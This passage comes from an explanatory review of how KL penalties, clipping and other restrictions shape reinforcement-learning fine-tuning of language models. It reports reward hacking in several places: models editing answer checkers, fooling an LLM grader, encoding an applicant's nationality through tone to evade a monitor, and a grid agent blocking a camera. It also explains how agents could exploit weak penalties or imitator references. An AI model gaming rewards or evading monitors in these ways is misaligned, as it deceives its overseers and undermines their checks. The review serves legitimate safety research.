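Here π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the reference policy, r(y) is its reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result into the first expression. The reference policy cancels, which leaves

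β log Z − β × KL divergence of π from π*

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is better than every other policy.

The table shows how often the best policy gives an answer that earns 1 more than all the others.

| Probability under the reference | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |
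| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change is abrupt. An answer with a reference probability of 0.1% becomes more likely than the rest when β falls below about 0.145, and a one-in-a-million answer does so below about 0.072. An exploit with the same reward and reference probability as a better answer becomes just as likely.

Developers of reasoning models often use much weaker penalties than these. DeepSeek used a strength of 0.001 for R1 (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *ARMOR*). At that strength, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by e^1000, so almost any answer that earns more reward would eventually become the most likely one. The main obstacle is then the shortage of samples described earlier. With 16 attempts per question, a one-in-a-million answer turns up about once in 62,500 questions.

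### Removing the penalty can narrow a model too

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without the penalty in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a task simple enough to prove results about. The model is given a start and a destination on a map of one-way links and must write a valid route. Many planning problems have this form. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking coloured blocks, each arrangement is a place on the map and each legal move is a link.

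The main map had 100 places, with a 15% chance of a link from any place to any other. A very small language model first trained to imitate random valid routes for about a fifth of the possible pairs of places. It then trained on the same pairs by policy gradient, which rewarded each valid route. The tests used new pairs.

Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its routes became less and less varied. Wang and colleagues drew 100 routes for each pair and counted the different valid ones. By the end, each pair had only one valid route, and accuracy on new pairs had started to fall.

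*Diversity collapse*, the loss of variety in the valid steps a model takes, provably continues even after the model has stopped making mistakes. On average, each further update leaves the model's choice among valid steps no closer to an even split. Suppose two steps are equally good and the model takes each half the time. If it takes one and earns a reward of 1, a single update with a step size of 1 raises that step's probability to about 73%. The model then tries the other step less often, even though that step would have earned the same reward.

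With a penalty, training settles at a point that resembles the earlier formula. Each possible next step has either no probability at all or a probability proportional to

its probability in the starting model × e^(chance that it leads to a valid route ÷ λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. This preserves variety, because equally good steps keep the proportions they had at the start. It also caps accuracy, because wrong steps keep some of their original probability. If the starting model gets the last step of a route right 70% of the time, the formula gives 86% at λ = 1 and about 95% at λ = 0.5. In the experiments, stronger penalties likewise gave more varied routes and lower training accuracy. They prevented the late decline on new pairs but limited how much the model could improve.

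Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps a starting model that is already capable but hinders a weak one. They also found that Q-learning avoided the trade-off on this task. Q-learning estimates the value of each step instead of adjusting probabilities directly, and in the long run it gave all valid steps the same score. But it needed a reward for every step and failed almost completely when only finished routes earned reward.

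Results from larger models conflict. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that a penalty of 0.0001 slowed the fall in its *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable its next word is. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that a penalty of 0.001 barely changed accuracy on a single attempt but greatly reduced the share of problems the model could solve within 128 attempts. The two teams measured different things, and a model with less predictable wording doesn't necessarily solve more problems.

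### How caps on each update hold back rare answers

The KL penalty limits how far a model moves from a fixed starting point. Most training methods also use *clipping* to limit how far it moves in each round. PPO and GRPO compare the new probability of each token (a word or part of a word) with its probability when the model wrote the answer. If the answer did well and the token's probability has risen by 20%, the update stops increasing it.

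*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains why this rule favours existing habits. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 in one round. For a token at 0.9, the cap is 1.08, which never restrains it because probabilities can't exceed 1. A token needs at least 22 rounds to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, even if it gains the full 20% each time, and it has to appear in a successful answer in every one of those rounds.

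The DAPO team raised the upper limit to 28%, a change they call *Clip-Higher*, which cuts the minimum to 16 rounds. They left the lower limit at 20% because loosening it would let training push the probability of rare tokens to zero. Clip-Higher kept the model's answers more varied and raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 36 to 38. A larger gain, from 42 to 50, came from skipping questions on which the group's attempts were all right or all wrong. The team used no KL penalty, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began.

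Later work reports mixed results for Clip-Higher. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports that it slows the fall in entropy in models that have already learned to follow instructions. In the training runs that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, it only delayed the collapse, though for long enough that it seemed to have prevented it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) extends the approach by setting looser limits for rare tokens and tighter ones for common tokens.

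*POPE* (2026) reports that on hard questions, a few updates cannot teach the model a whole solution that it almost never writes, but they can make single tokens in it more likely, such as "Wait" or "maybe". These tokens make the next token less predictable, so entropy rises even though the model hasn't learned the solution.

Entropy can even rise while a model's final answers become more alike. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared ProRL, a model from NVIDIA's work on prolonged training, with its starting model. Entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Accuracy also rose, from 54.5% to 65.4%, which would be expected to make the answers more alike. Even so, developers can't rely on token entropy to show that a model is still trying different approaches.

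### Too weak to protect, too strong to improve

Huang and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty could stop a model from getting worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on AIME 2024 peaked, then continued from that point at several penalty strengths, with the peak model as the reference policy. When they used the original model as the reference instead, performance fell quickly.

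Without a penalty, the model kept earning more reward on its training questions while its AIME score dropped. Penalty strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the drop. A strength of 1 prevented the drop, but the model also stopped improving.

Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of the weaker penalties to the way the KL penalty averages over the answers the model gives now, which means that answers the model has dropped barely affect it. For a question with two possible answers, raising one of them from one in a thousand to one in two gives a divergence of 2.76, as in the earlier example. Cutting an answer from one in two to one in a thousand gives only 0.69, and cutting it to one in a million adds less than 0.01. The penalty is therefore about four times as large for bringing back a rare answer as for giving up a common one. At a strength of 0.001, the penalty for abandoning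 a good approach altogether is less than a thousandth of a point of reward.

Under the formula, equally good answers keep their proportions at the exact optimum. But when the penalty is weak, the pull towards that optimum is so slight that chance can easily outweigh it.

Their own method, ARMOR, adds one correct answer from the reference policy to every group of attempts, so that training keeps reinforcing approaches the model might otherwise lose. It also replaces the penalty with a looser cap on updates. The cap on a token's probability becomes

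1.2 × its present probability + 0.2 × (1 − α) ÷ α × its reference probability

where α is the weight that the method gives to the current model. With α = 0.5, a token that has fallen to 1% but has a reference probability of 20% can rise to 5.2% in one round, instead of 1.2%. ARMOR prevented the drop and allowed further gains with two different models and two training methods.

The method helps a model recover what the reference could already do. It gives almost no extra room to a token that is rare in both the model and the reference. Because the added answers only have to be correct, they could also bring back a flaw that the reward does not measure.

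### Moving the reference

Developers can also let the reference policy change. Liu and colleagues found that the KL term gradually came to dominate training, so updates had less and less effect. They responded with a *reference reset*, replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the model, as DeepSeek's team did. They also cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates.

The training took eight stages. Towards the end of the first, the model's scores became unstable, and its programming scores fell sharply when training continued in the same way. After a reset, with other settings unchanged, scores improved again. This is the cleanest evidence for resets, because later stages also changed the data, the reward or the number of attempts. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the new reference from that of clearing the optimiser. Overall, the model gained 14.7 percentage points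 in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format.

Resetting the reference weakens the penalty over time, for exploits as well as for improvements. Suppose β is 0.2 and a better answer has a reference probability of 0.1% and a reward advantage of 1. By the formula, training can raise that probability to 13%. If the developers then reset the reference, a second stage starts from 13% and can raise it to 96%. Two stages with β at 0.2 allow as much change as one stage with β at 0.1. A reset also removes from the reference anything the model has lost by then.

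In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) used training to pull a model towards corrected versions of its own answers instead of towards a fixed reference. After the model answers a question, its original version corrects the answer, changing as little as possible. If the answer was fine, the original version copies it word for word, and the pull almost disappears.

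On dialogue and programming tasks, a model with an ordinary KL penalty stopped improving early, and a model with no constraint improved for a while and then collapsed. The model with the editor kept improving as it moved further from its starting point. Ma and colleagues had deliberately raised the learning rate until training with the ordinary penalty began to break down, so these conditions suited their method. In a separate comparison, a small programming model averaged 25.2% on four benchmarks before training, 29.3% after DAPO and 33.0% after DAPO with the editor. Adding the editor made training take 48% longer.

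An editor may also leave flaws in place. Ma and colleagues use a correction only if it earns more reward than the original answer. This filter keeps bad edits out of training, but it also discards any correction whose benefit the reward doesn't measure.

### Does training find new behaviour or select among old ones?

All of these methods assume that the model can already produce the better answer. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning can give a language model new abilities when a program checks each answer, as in mathematics and coding.

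Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training by giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more within 128 attempts before training than after. In a separate run, a model's single-attempt accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts steadily fell. That run had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't have caused that decline.

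A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on problems that the models rarely solved. On the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck therefore explains little of the result. They also found that a model trained on a stronger model's written answers did better than it had before training at every number of attempts, so a model of this size can learn new approaches if someone supplies them.

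ProRL argued in 2025 that longer training could expand what a model can do, with the largest gains likely in areas where the starting model was weak. The training combined varied tasks with a small KL penalty and resets of the reference model. Wu and colleagues then tested ProRL models question by question, allowing between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts for most questions. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved 2,388.

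With more attempts, ProRL kept its lead over the starting model on some tasks and lost it on others. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of questions at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead however many attempts the models had. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of questions at the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

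A question counts as lost in these tests if every attempt fails, but the model may still be able to solve it. A model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail all 4,096 attempts about 96% of the time. However, chance alone would produce gains as well as losses, so it is unlikely to explain losses more than three times as large as the gains. Wu and colleagues found net losses in all the models they compared this way, including some with 14 billion parameters, where the losses were small.

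They also trained one model on the same problems in two ways. Imitating worked solutions maintained or widened the range of questions the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while DAPO narrowed that range on four. DAPO often did better when the model had only a few attempts, which is how most people use one.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled exactly which approaches a small model knew. They invented an arithmetic with 11 numbers under scrambled names, so that ordinary mathematical knowledge was of little use. In half the problems, the model had to apply a series of steps to a known number. *Forward* reasoning, which works through the steps in order, suits these problems. In the other half, the model had to find the starting number from the result. *Backward* reasoning, which starts from the result and undoes each step, works better there.

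They taught models one or both approaches on problems with two to five steps, then used GRPO on problems with six to nine. The table gives accuracy on the longer problems before and after GRPO.

| Approaches taught | Find the result | Find the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

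A model that knew both approaches quickly learned which one to use for each kind of problem, and training made its backward reasoning far more reliable on long problems. But a model that knew only one approach never discovered the other, and made no progress on problems that required it. Similarly, training extended a model's ability to solve problems with several chained parts to longer chains if it had seen two-part examples, but otherwise produced no improvement.

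All the reported GRPO runs used a KL penalty of 0.05 or 0.1, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would have found without one. The main obstacle was more likely that the missing approach never appeared in the model's groups of eight attempts, and probably not the penalty. When the task is to find the starting number, backward reasoning earns about 0.85 more reward than forward reasoning. With a penalty of 0.05, the formula multiplies the odds of backward reasoning by e^17, or about 24 million, which is enough to raise an approach's probability from one in a million to 96%.

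Both sides of the dispute now agree that training makes existing abilities much more reliable, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that it can extend them to harder problems. They leave open whether continued training on difficult problems can produce new abilities, as ProRL suggests it can. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a planned curriculum can take a model beyond its starting point. The evidence for a limit comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters and from particular training recipes, so it doesn't establish a limit for larger models or longer training.

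### What the penalty would do to a harmful habit

These experiments measured accuracy, variety and skill. None gave the reference model a harmful trait and then varied the penalty, so they are better evidence about ability than about harm. But the formula does have implications for harm.

Suppose a coding model writes programs that work, but 90% of them contain a security hole. The reward checks only whether a program works, so safe and unsafe programs get the same reward. At the optimum, the ratio stays at nine to one however strong the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and resetting the reference doesn't change it. Without a penalty, diversity collapse could lead the model to write only one kind of program, more likely the unsafe kind because the model writes it more often.

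Now suppose the developers notice the problem and deduct 0.5 for each security hole. The share of unsafe programs at the new optimum depends on β:

| Strength of the penalty | Unsafe programs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 0.2 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 6% |

A strong penalty would preserve most of the habit even though the reward now counts the harm.

Small corrections lose even more of their effect. If the developers deduct only 0.01 from the reward for unsafe programs, the best policy without a penalty for leaving the starting point contains no unsafe programs, because even a tiny difference in reward is enough to rule them out. With a penalty of strength 0.1, the unsafe share falls only from 90% to 89%. The penalty also protects a model when the reward is slightly wrong, for example if a faulty checker takes 0.01 off safe programs. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a related result for a bonus that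 favours varied behaviour rather than closeness to a reference. The bonus ensures that small changes in reward have only small effects, whereas without it a tiny change can switch the best policy abruptly from one behaviour to another.

Researchers could test these predictions by training a model to write unsafe code, using that model as the reference, and applying the same deduction at several penalty strengths. At a strength of 0.001, the formula predicts that the habit will almost disappear. If the habit persisted at that strength, the model probably wrote too few safe programs for training to reinforce, in which case weakening the penalty further would not help.

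## Does restricting an agent stop it from learning to exploit its reward?

A limit on exploration can preserve a model's old flaws, but it can also stop the model from learning new ones. When the reward is wrong, exploration is how an agent finds the error and learns to exploit it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well, but its agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. An agent restricted to playing much as people do would probably have stayed out of the lagoon, much as pessimism kept the simulated hopper upright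 when its rewards were wrong.

### How far can training go before it does harm?

Language models can exploit a *reward model*, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Training a language model to score highly on it improves the answers at first but eventually makes them worse, an effect researchers call *over-optimisation*.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Human ratings were too expensive, so the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model to maximise a proxy's score and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

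If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a measures the early benefit of training and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors offset that benefit. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 20 and falls back to its starting level at about 148. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which moves the peak to a higher divergence, and more comparison data also reduced over-optimisation.

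A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It made the model stop closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the penalised model had a higher proxy score and no measurable gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, the penalty protects a model only if its strength is set so that the model stops near the peak gold score, and designers can't locate that peak without the true reward.

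Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended this work with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their law also accounts for the amount of preference data and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

### Limiting actions or limiting situations

An agent can reach an unfamiliar state through a series of familiar-looking actions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a controller that doses insulin for a simulated diabetes patient. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the controller gives slightly less each time. Every dose is close to what the original policy would give, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

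They therefore propose limiting how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there, compared with a trusted *base policy*. Their theorem assumes that the faulty reward and the true one have a correlation of r under the base policy, and that the agent does nothing the base policy never does. Then

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

Each improvement is measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the base policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. If r is 0.6 and χ² is 1, a proxy improvement of 1 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.33. If χ² is 4, the proxy improvement must exceed 1.6 for the theorem to guarantee any true improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost no limit on action probabilities alone can give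 such a guarantee.

They tested both kinds of limit in five settings, each with a plausible but faulty reward. In the traffic task, for example, the reward was average speed, and unrestricted agents learned to block the motorway's on-ramps so that cars already on it could go faster. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using χ² for both limits. Higher (less negative) numbers are better.

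| Task | Base policy | No limit | Limit on actions | Limit on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions | – |

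Without a limit, every agent did much worse than the base policy. Both limits prevented this, but only agents under the limit on situations and actions did clearly better than the base policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The two limits are identical for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ once a model holds long conversations or uses tools.

The protection limited improvement in the pandemic task, where the restricted agent achieved only about a ninth of the improvement that the true reward made possible. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the best strength for each limit. A designer without the true reward would have to guess the strength or estimate r.

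The χ² measure also penalises making rare behaviour more likely much more heavily than KL does. In the earlier KL example, the penalty for raising an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in two was 19 times the penalty for raising it from one in four to one in two. Under χ², it is about 750 times as large. This helps to block strange exploits, but it equally discourages a correction that the base policy rarely made.

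### Recent tests on language models

The KL penalty remains the most common defence against reward hacking, according to Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*. However, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows training and may not improve results.

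Small models readily exploit their rewards. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that when nothing discouraged cheating on a set of coding tasks with a shortcut, Phi-4-mini cheated 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%. The two models solved only 1.2% and 1.9%, respectively, of a set of programming problems.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) confirmed that strengthening the usual defence, a KL penalty, kept answers closer to human writing but limited the gain in reward. It proposes instead rewarding a model both for passing an automatic check and for giving answers that a second network cannot tell from human examples. In a test where 10% of those examples contained cheating, this method nearly matched training on the true reward, with very little cheating. Models that only imitated the examples also cheated little but barely improved at the task.

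Ackermann and colleagues penalise steep gradients instead of distance from the starting model, so the model can still move a long way. They argue that when a model exploits its reward, a small change in the answer, such as its formatting, often changes the reward sharply. In one run, a small model learned to fool the language model that was marking its mathematics, and the gradient rose sharply as its true performance collapsed. Penalising the gradient prevented this, and worked better than a KL penalty across their tests. But their theory doesn't rule out exploits where the reward is wrong for many similar answers.

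Models can also respond to penalties on particular exploits by looking for new ones. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) varied the penalties in simulated systems of rules and found that models kept searching for loopholes that satisfied the new rules, as long as some reward remained available.

### When the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount

Even a policy with a tiny KL divergence can exploit a reward that contains rare, enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as true usefulness plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Their argument has four steps:

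1. Choose a very high threshold t, and consider all the answers whose reward exceeds it.
2. Raise the combined probability of those answers to c/t, where c is a chosen number, and scale down the rest slightly.
3. The average reward rises by about c or more, because answers worth over t now appear c/t of the time.
4. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much more likely those answers have become. With a heavy tail, this product shrinks towards zero as t grows.

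The following figures use c = 10 and compare a heavy tail, where the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a model could behave normally 99.999% of the time and still gain at least 10 points of average reward with almost no penalty. If true usefulness has a light tail, the model becomes no more useful than it was at the start. Whether the rare exploits also cause harm depends on what they are.

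The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. It also requires rewards that can become extremely large, so it does not apply to a checker that gives only 0 or 1. Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of usefulness. In that case, weakening the penalty lets true usefulness grow without limit, provided that usefulness has no upper bound. Independence is doubtful in practice, which may explain why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation anyway.

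Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of random or generated texts with two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A model that gave the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. They did not search every possible text, so extreme errors could still exist. Capping the reward would remove a heavy tail, but a share-trading agent would then get the same reward for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

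### When the model to stay close to is only guessing

Another objection is that developers want an agent to stay close to how trustworthy people behave, but in practice the reference policy is a model that imitates people. Suppose a person never sends a certain dangerous command, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite KL divergence from the person.

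Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a capable agent could exploit this difference:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't rule out behaviour that its records neither show nor exclude, so it gives that behaviour some probability.
2. It gives more probability to simple behaviour than to complicated behaviour.
3. Strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
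4. The agent can therefore wait for something unprecedented and switch to such a strategy for a small, one-off KL cost.

The proof pairs every program that might describe the person with another that behaves identically until some new event, then maximises reward. Because the event has never happened, both programs fit the records equally well, just as a decoy fits everything a greedy learner has seen. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the imitator must give the second program at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. Switching then produces a KL divergence of at most about 14, or only 0.0014 per action over 10,000 actions.

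More records barely help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the records, which no real system can do. It also assumes that the agent can find strategies with nearly the maximum reward, and the danger arises only if those strategies are bad. A tight enough limit on the total divergence would still prevent the switch.

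A test with the language model Mixtral supports part of the argument. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, while Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 per conversation. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, which scored a neutral 0.5. With a budget of 10, it did this less consistently. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, and staying silent after that added almost none.

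GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the budget-20 agent's 89% of the time, and to the budget-10 agent's 85% of the time. Both agents taught poorly, but neither was dangerous. A budget of 10 allows behaviour that the imitator shows about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often. The test does not support the third step, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

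The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any model gives it. If three models put the dangerous command at 0.3%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator puts it at zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. If one of the models is accurate, keeping the agent close to this imitator restricts it at least as much as keeping it close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and it would also rule out any improvement that the person would never have made.

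### Learning only from steps an overseer approves

A designer can also let an agent try exploits during training without rewarding the steps that prepare for them. Google DeepMind's MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) does this for exploits that need several steps (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future, so later rewards do not reinforce it.

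Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. Easy and thorough tests are equally valid, so either kind earns 1 point. The program then earns 1 point if the tests are easy and 0.5 if they are thorough. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with both rewards, 2 points for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA credits that step with only its own 1 point in either case, which removes the incentive to make the next step easier. An overseer who values thoroughness can add a bonus for it.

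Farquhar and colleagues tried this coding task with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary training produced high rewards, but the programs did badly on a hidden set of better tests. Training with MONA produced lower measured rewards but programs that did better on the hidden tests, even though the overseer did not check how thorough the agent's own tests were.

In a second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The data was biased so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more critically for an applicant of one nationality than for another.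 With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, which were about as accurate as they could be without that information.

The third task was a grid world where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. Agents trained to plan far ahead learned to block a camera with one box so that they could score twice, but MONA agents did not. But when the overseer's judgements were very noisy, an agent trained one step at a time performed poorly and needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task.

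MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging whether a plan looks good without seeing how it turns out. In another version of the loan task, approval depended on the result after a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to that copy through the tone of its summary. MONA also can't stop exploits that need only one step, such as writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

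MONA's main drawback is that agents cannot learn good strategies if the overseer fails to see their value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits people could still detect and correct. The same drawback could entrench a flawed habit, because if the agent finds by chance a better way of working that the overseer doesn't recognise, training doesn't use the evidence that it worked.

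### Does it matter when the restriction begins?

A restriction that starts after an agent has found an exploit may preserve it. None of these experiments tested this directly, because none applied the same restriction both before and after an exploit appeared. The closest evidence shows how much the outcome depends on the starting model.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the file that checked the answers. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by editing the files. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

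The team then trained the other models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They kept only examples that passed the check, but 1.2% of these passed by cheating. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, later cheated more than 96% of the time. Some others cheated less, and Llama 3.1 8B almost never did. Three smaller models started cheating earlier when a higher share of the examples contained cheating, even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

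The examples also affected how a model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B overrode the checker in nearly every case, while a model that discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number.

A KL penalty would not necessarily have prevented this, because equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions relative to each other, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) also notes. If a model solves a puzzle half the time and cheats 1% of the time, cheating can rise only to about 2% at the optimum. On a harder puzzle that it solves 0.1% of the time, with the same 1% cheating rate, cheating can rise to about 91%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) concludes that the penalty keeps exploits rare only if they were already rare in the reference model and the permitted change is small.

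The table below shows how timing would matter, as inferred from the KL formula rather than from experiments. In the first two rows, the exploit earns 1 more than an honest answer. In the last row, it earns 1 less because developers have noticed the exploit and changed the reward.

| Exploit rate in the reference model | Reward for the exploit | Penalty strength 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
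| One in a million | 1 more | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 1.2% | 1 more | 3.2% | 64% | 99.6% |
| 96% | 1 less | 90% | 14% | 0.1% |

A penalty of strength 1 is the best of the three at keeping an exploit rare but the worst at removing a habit that has become common, as with the programs that contained security holes. Developers who repair a model after it has learned to exploit its reward therefore need a weaker penalty or a different reference model. This matters for proposals such as *IR³* (2026), which retrains such a model while a KL term holds it close to the version that learned the exploit.

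Resetting the reference weakens the penalty over time, so it could turn early protection into late protection of this kind. At a penalty strength of 0.2, an exploit that starts at one in a million could reach 77% after two resets, assuming it keeps its full advantage in every stage. In practice, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets improved results on a summarisation task, where they seemed to steer the model towards regions where the reward was more accurate.

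Developers could avoid the problem by using a version of the model from before the exploit began as the reference, but they would have to know when that was. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the models almost never cheated after training on the contaminated examples, and most of the cheating emerged within the next 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A routine check of the reference model could easily have missed the problem.

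## Can an agent learn about actions it is not allowed to take?

An agent that avoids an action gets no evidence about it from its own behaviour, but it could get evidence from practice where mistakes do no harm, a cautious policy trained earlier, a mentor, or reports of how the action worked out for others. All of these reduce the need for the deliberate risks that an optimistic explorer such as ORAC takes.

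Outside sources of information help only if they cover the actions the agent is not allowed to try. In a warehouse where every driver cuts a corner used by pedestrians, for example, the drivers' records never include the longer, safer route that the corrected reward favours.

### Practising under looser limits

In *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024) describe training an agent with two cost limits, a loose one for practice and a strict one for use. Their example is rescue workers who can survive three minutes in freezing water but can practise in warmer water, where they have fifteen. The paper's method, the Cost-Limit Curriculum (CLiC), starts at the loose limit and gradually tightens it to the strict one. CLiC works with existing algorithms, and the paper tests it with CPO and with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts a penalty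 on cost.

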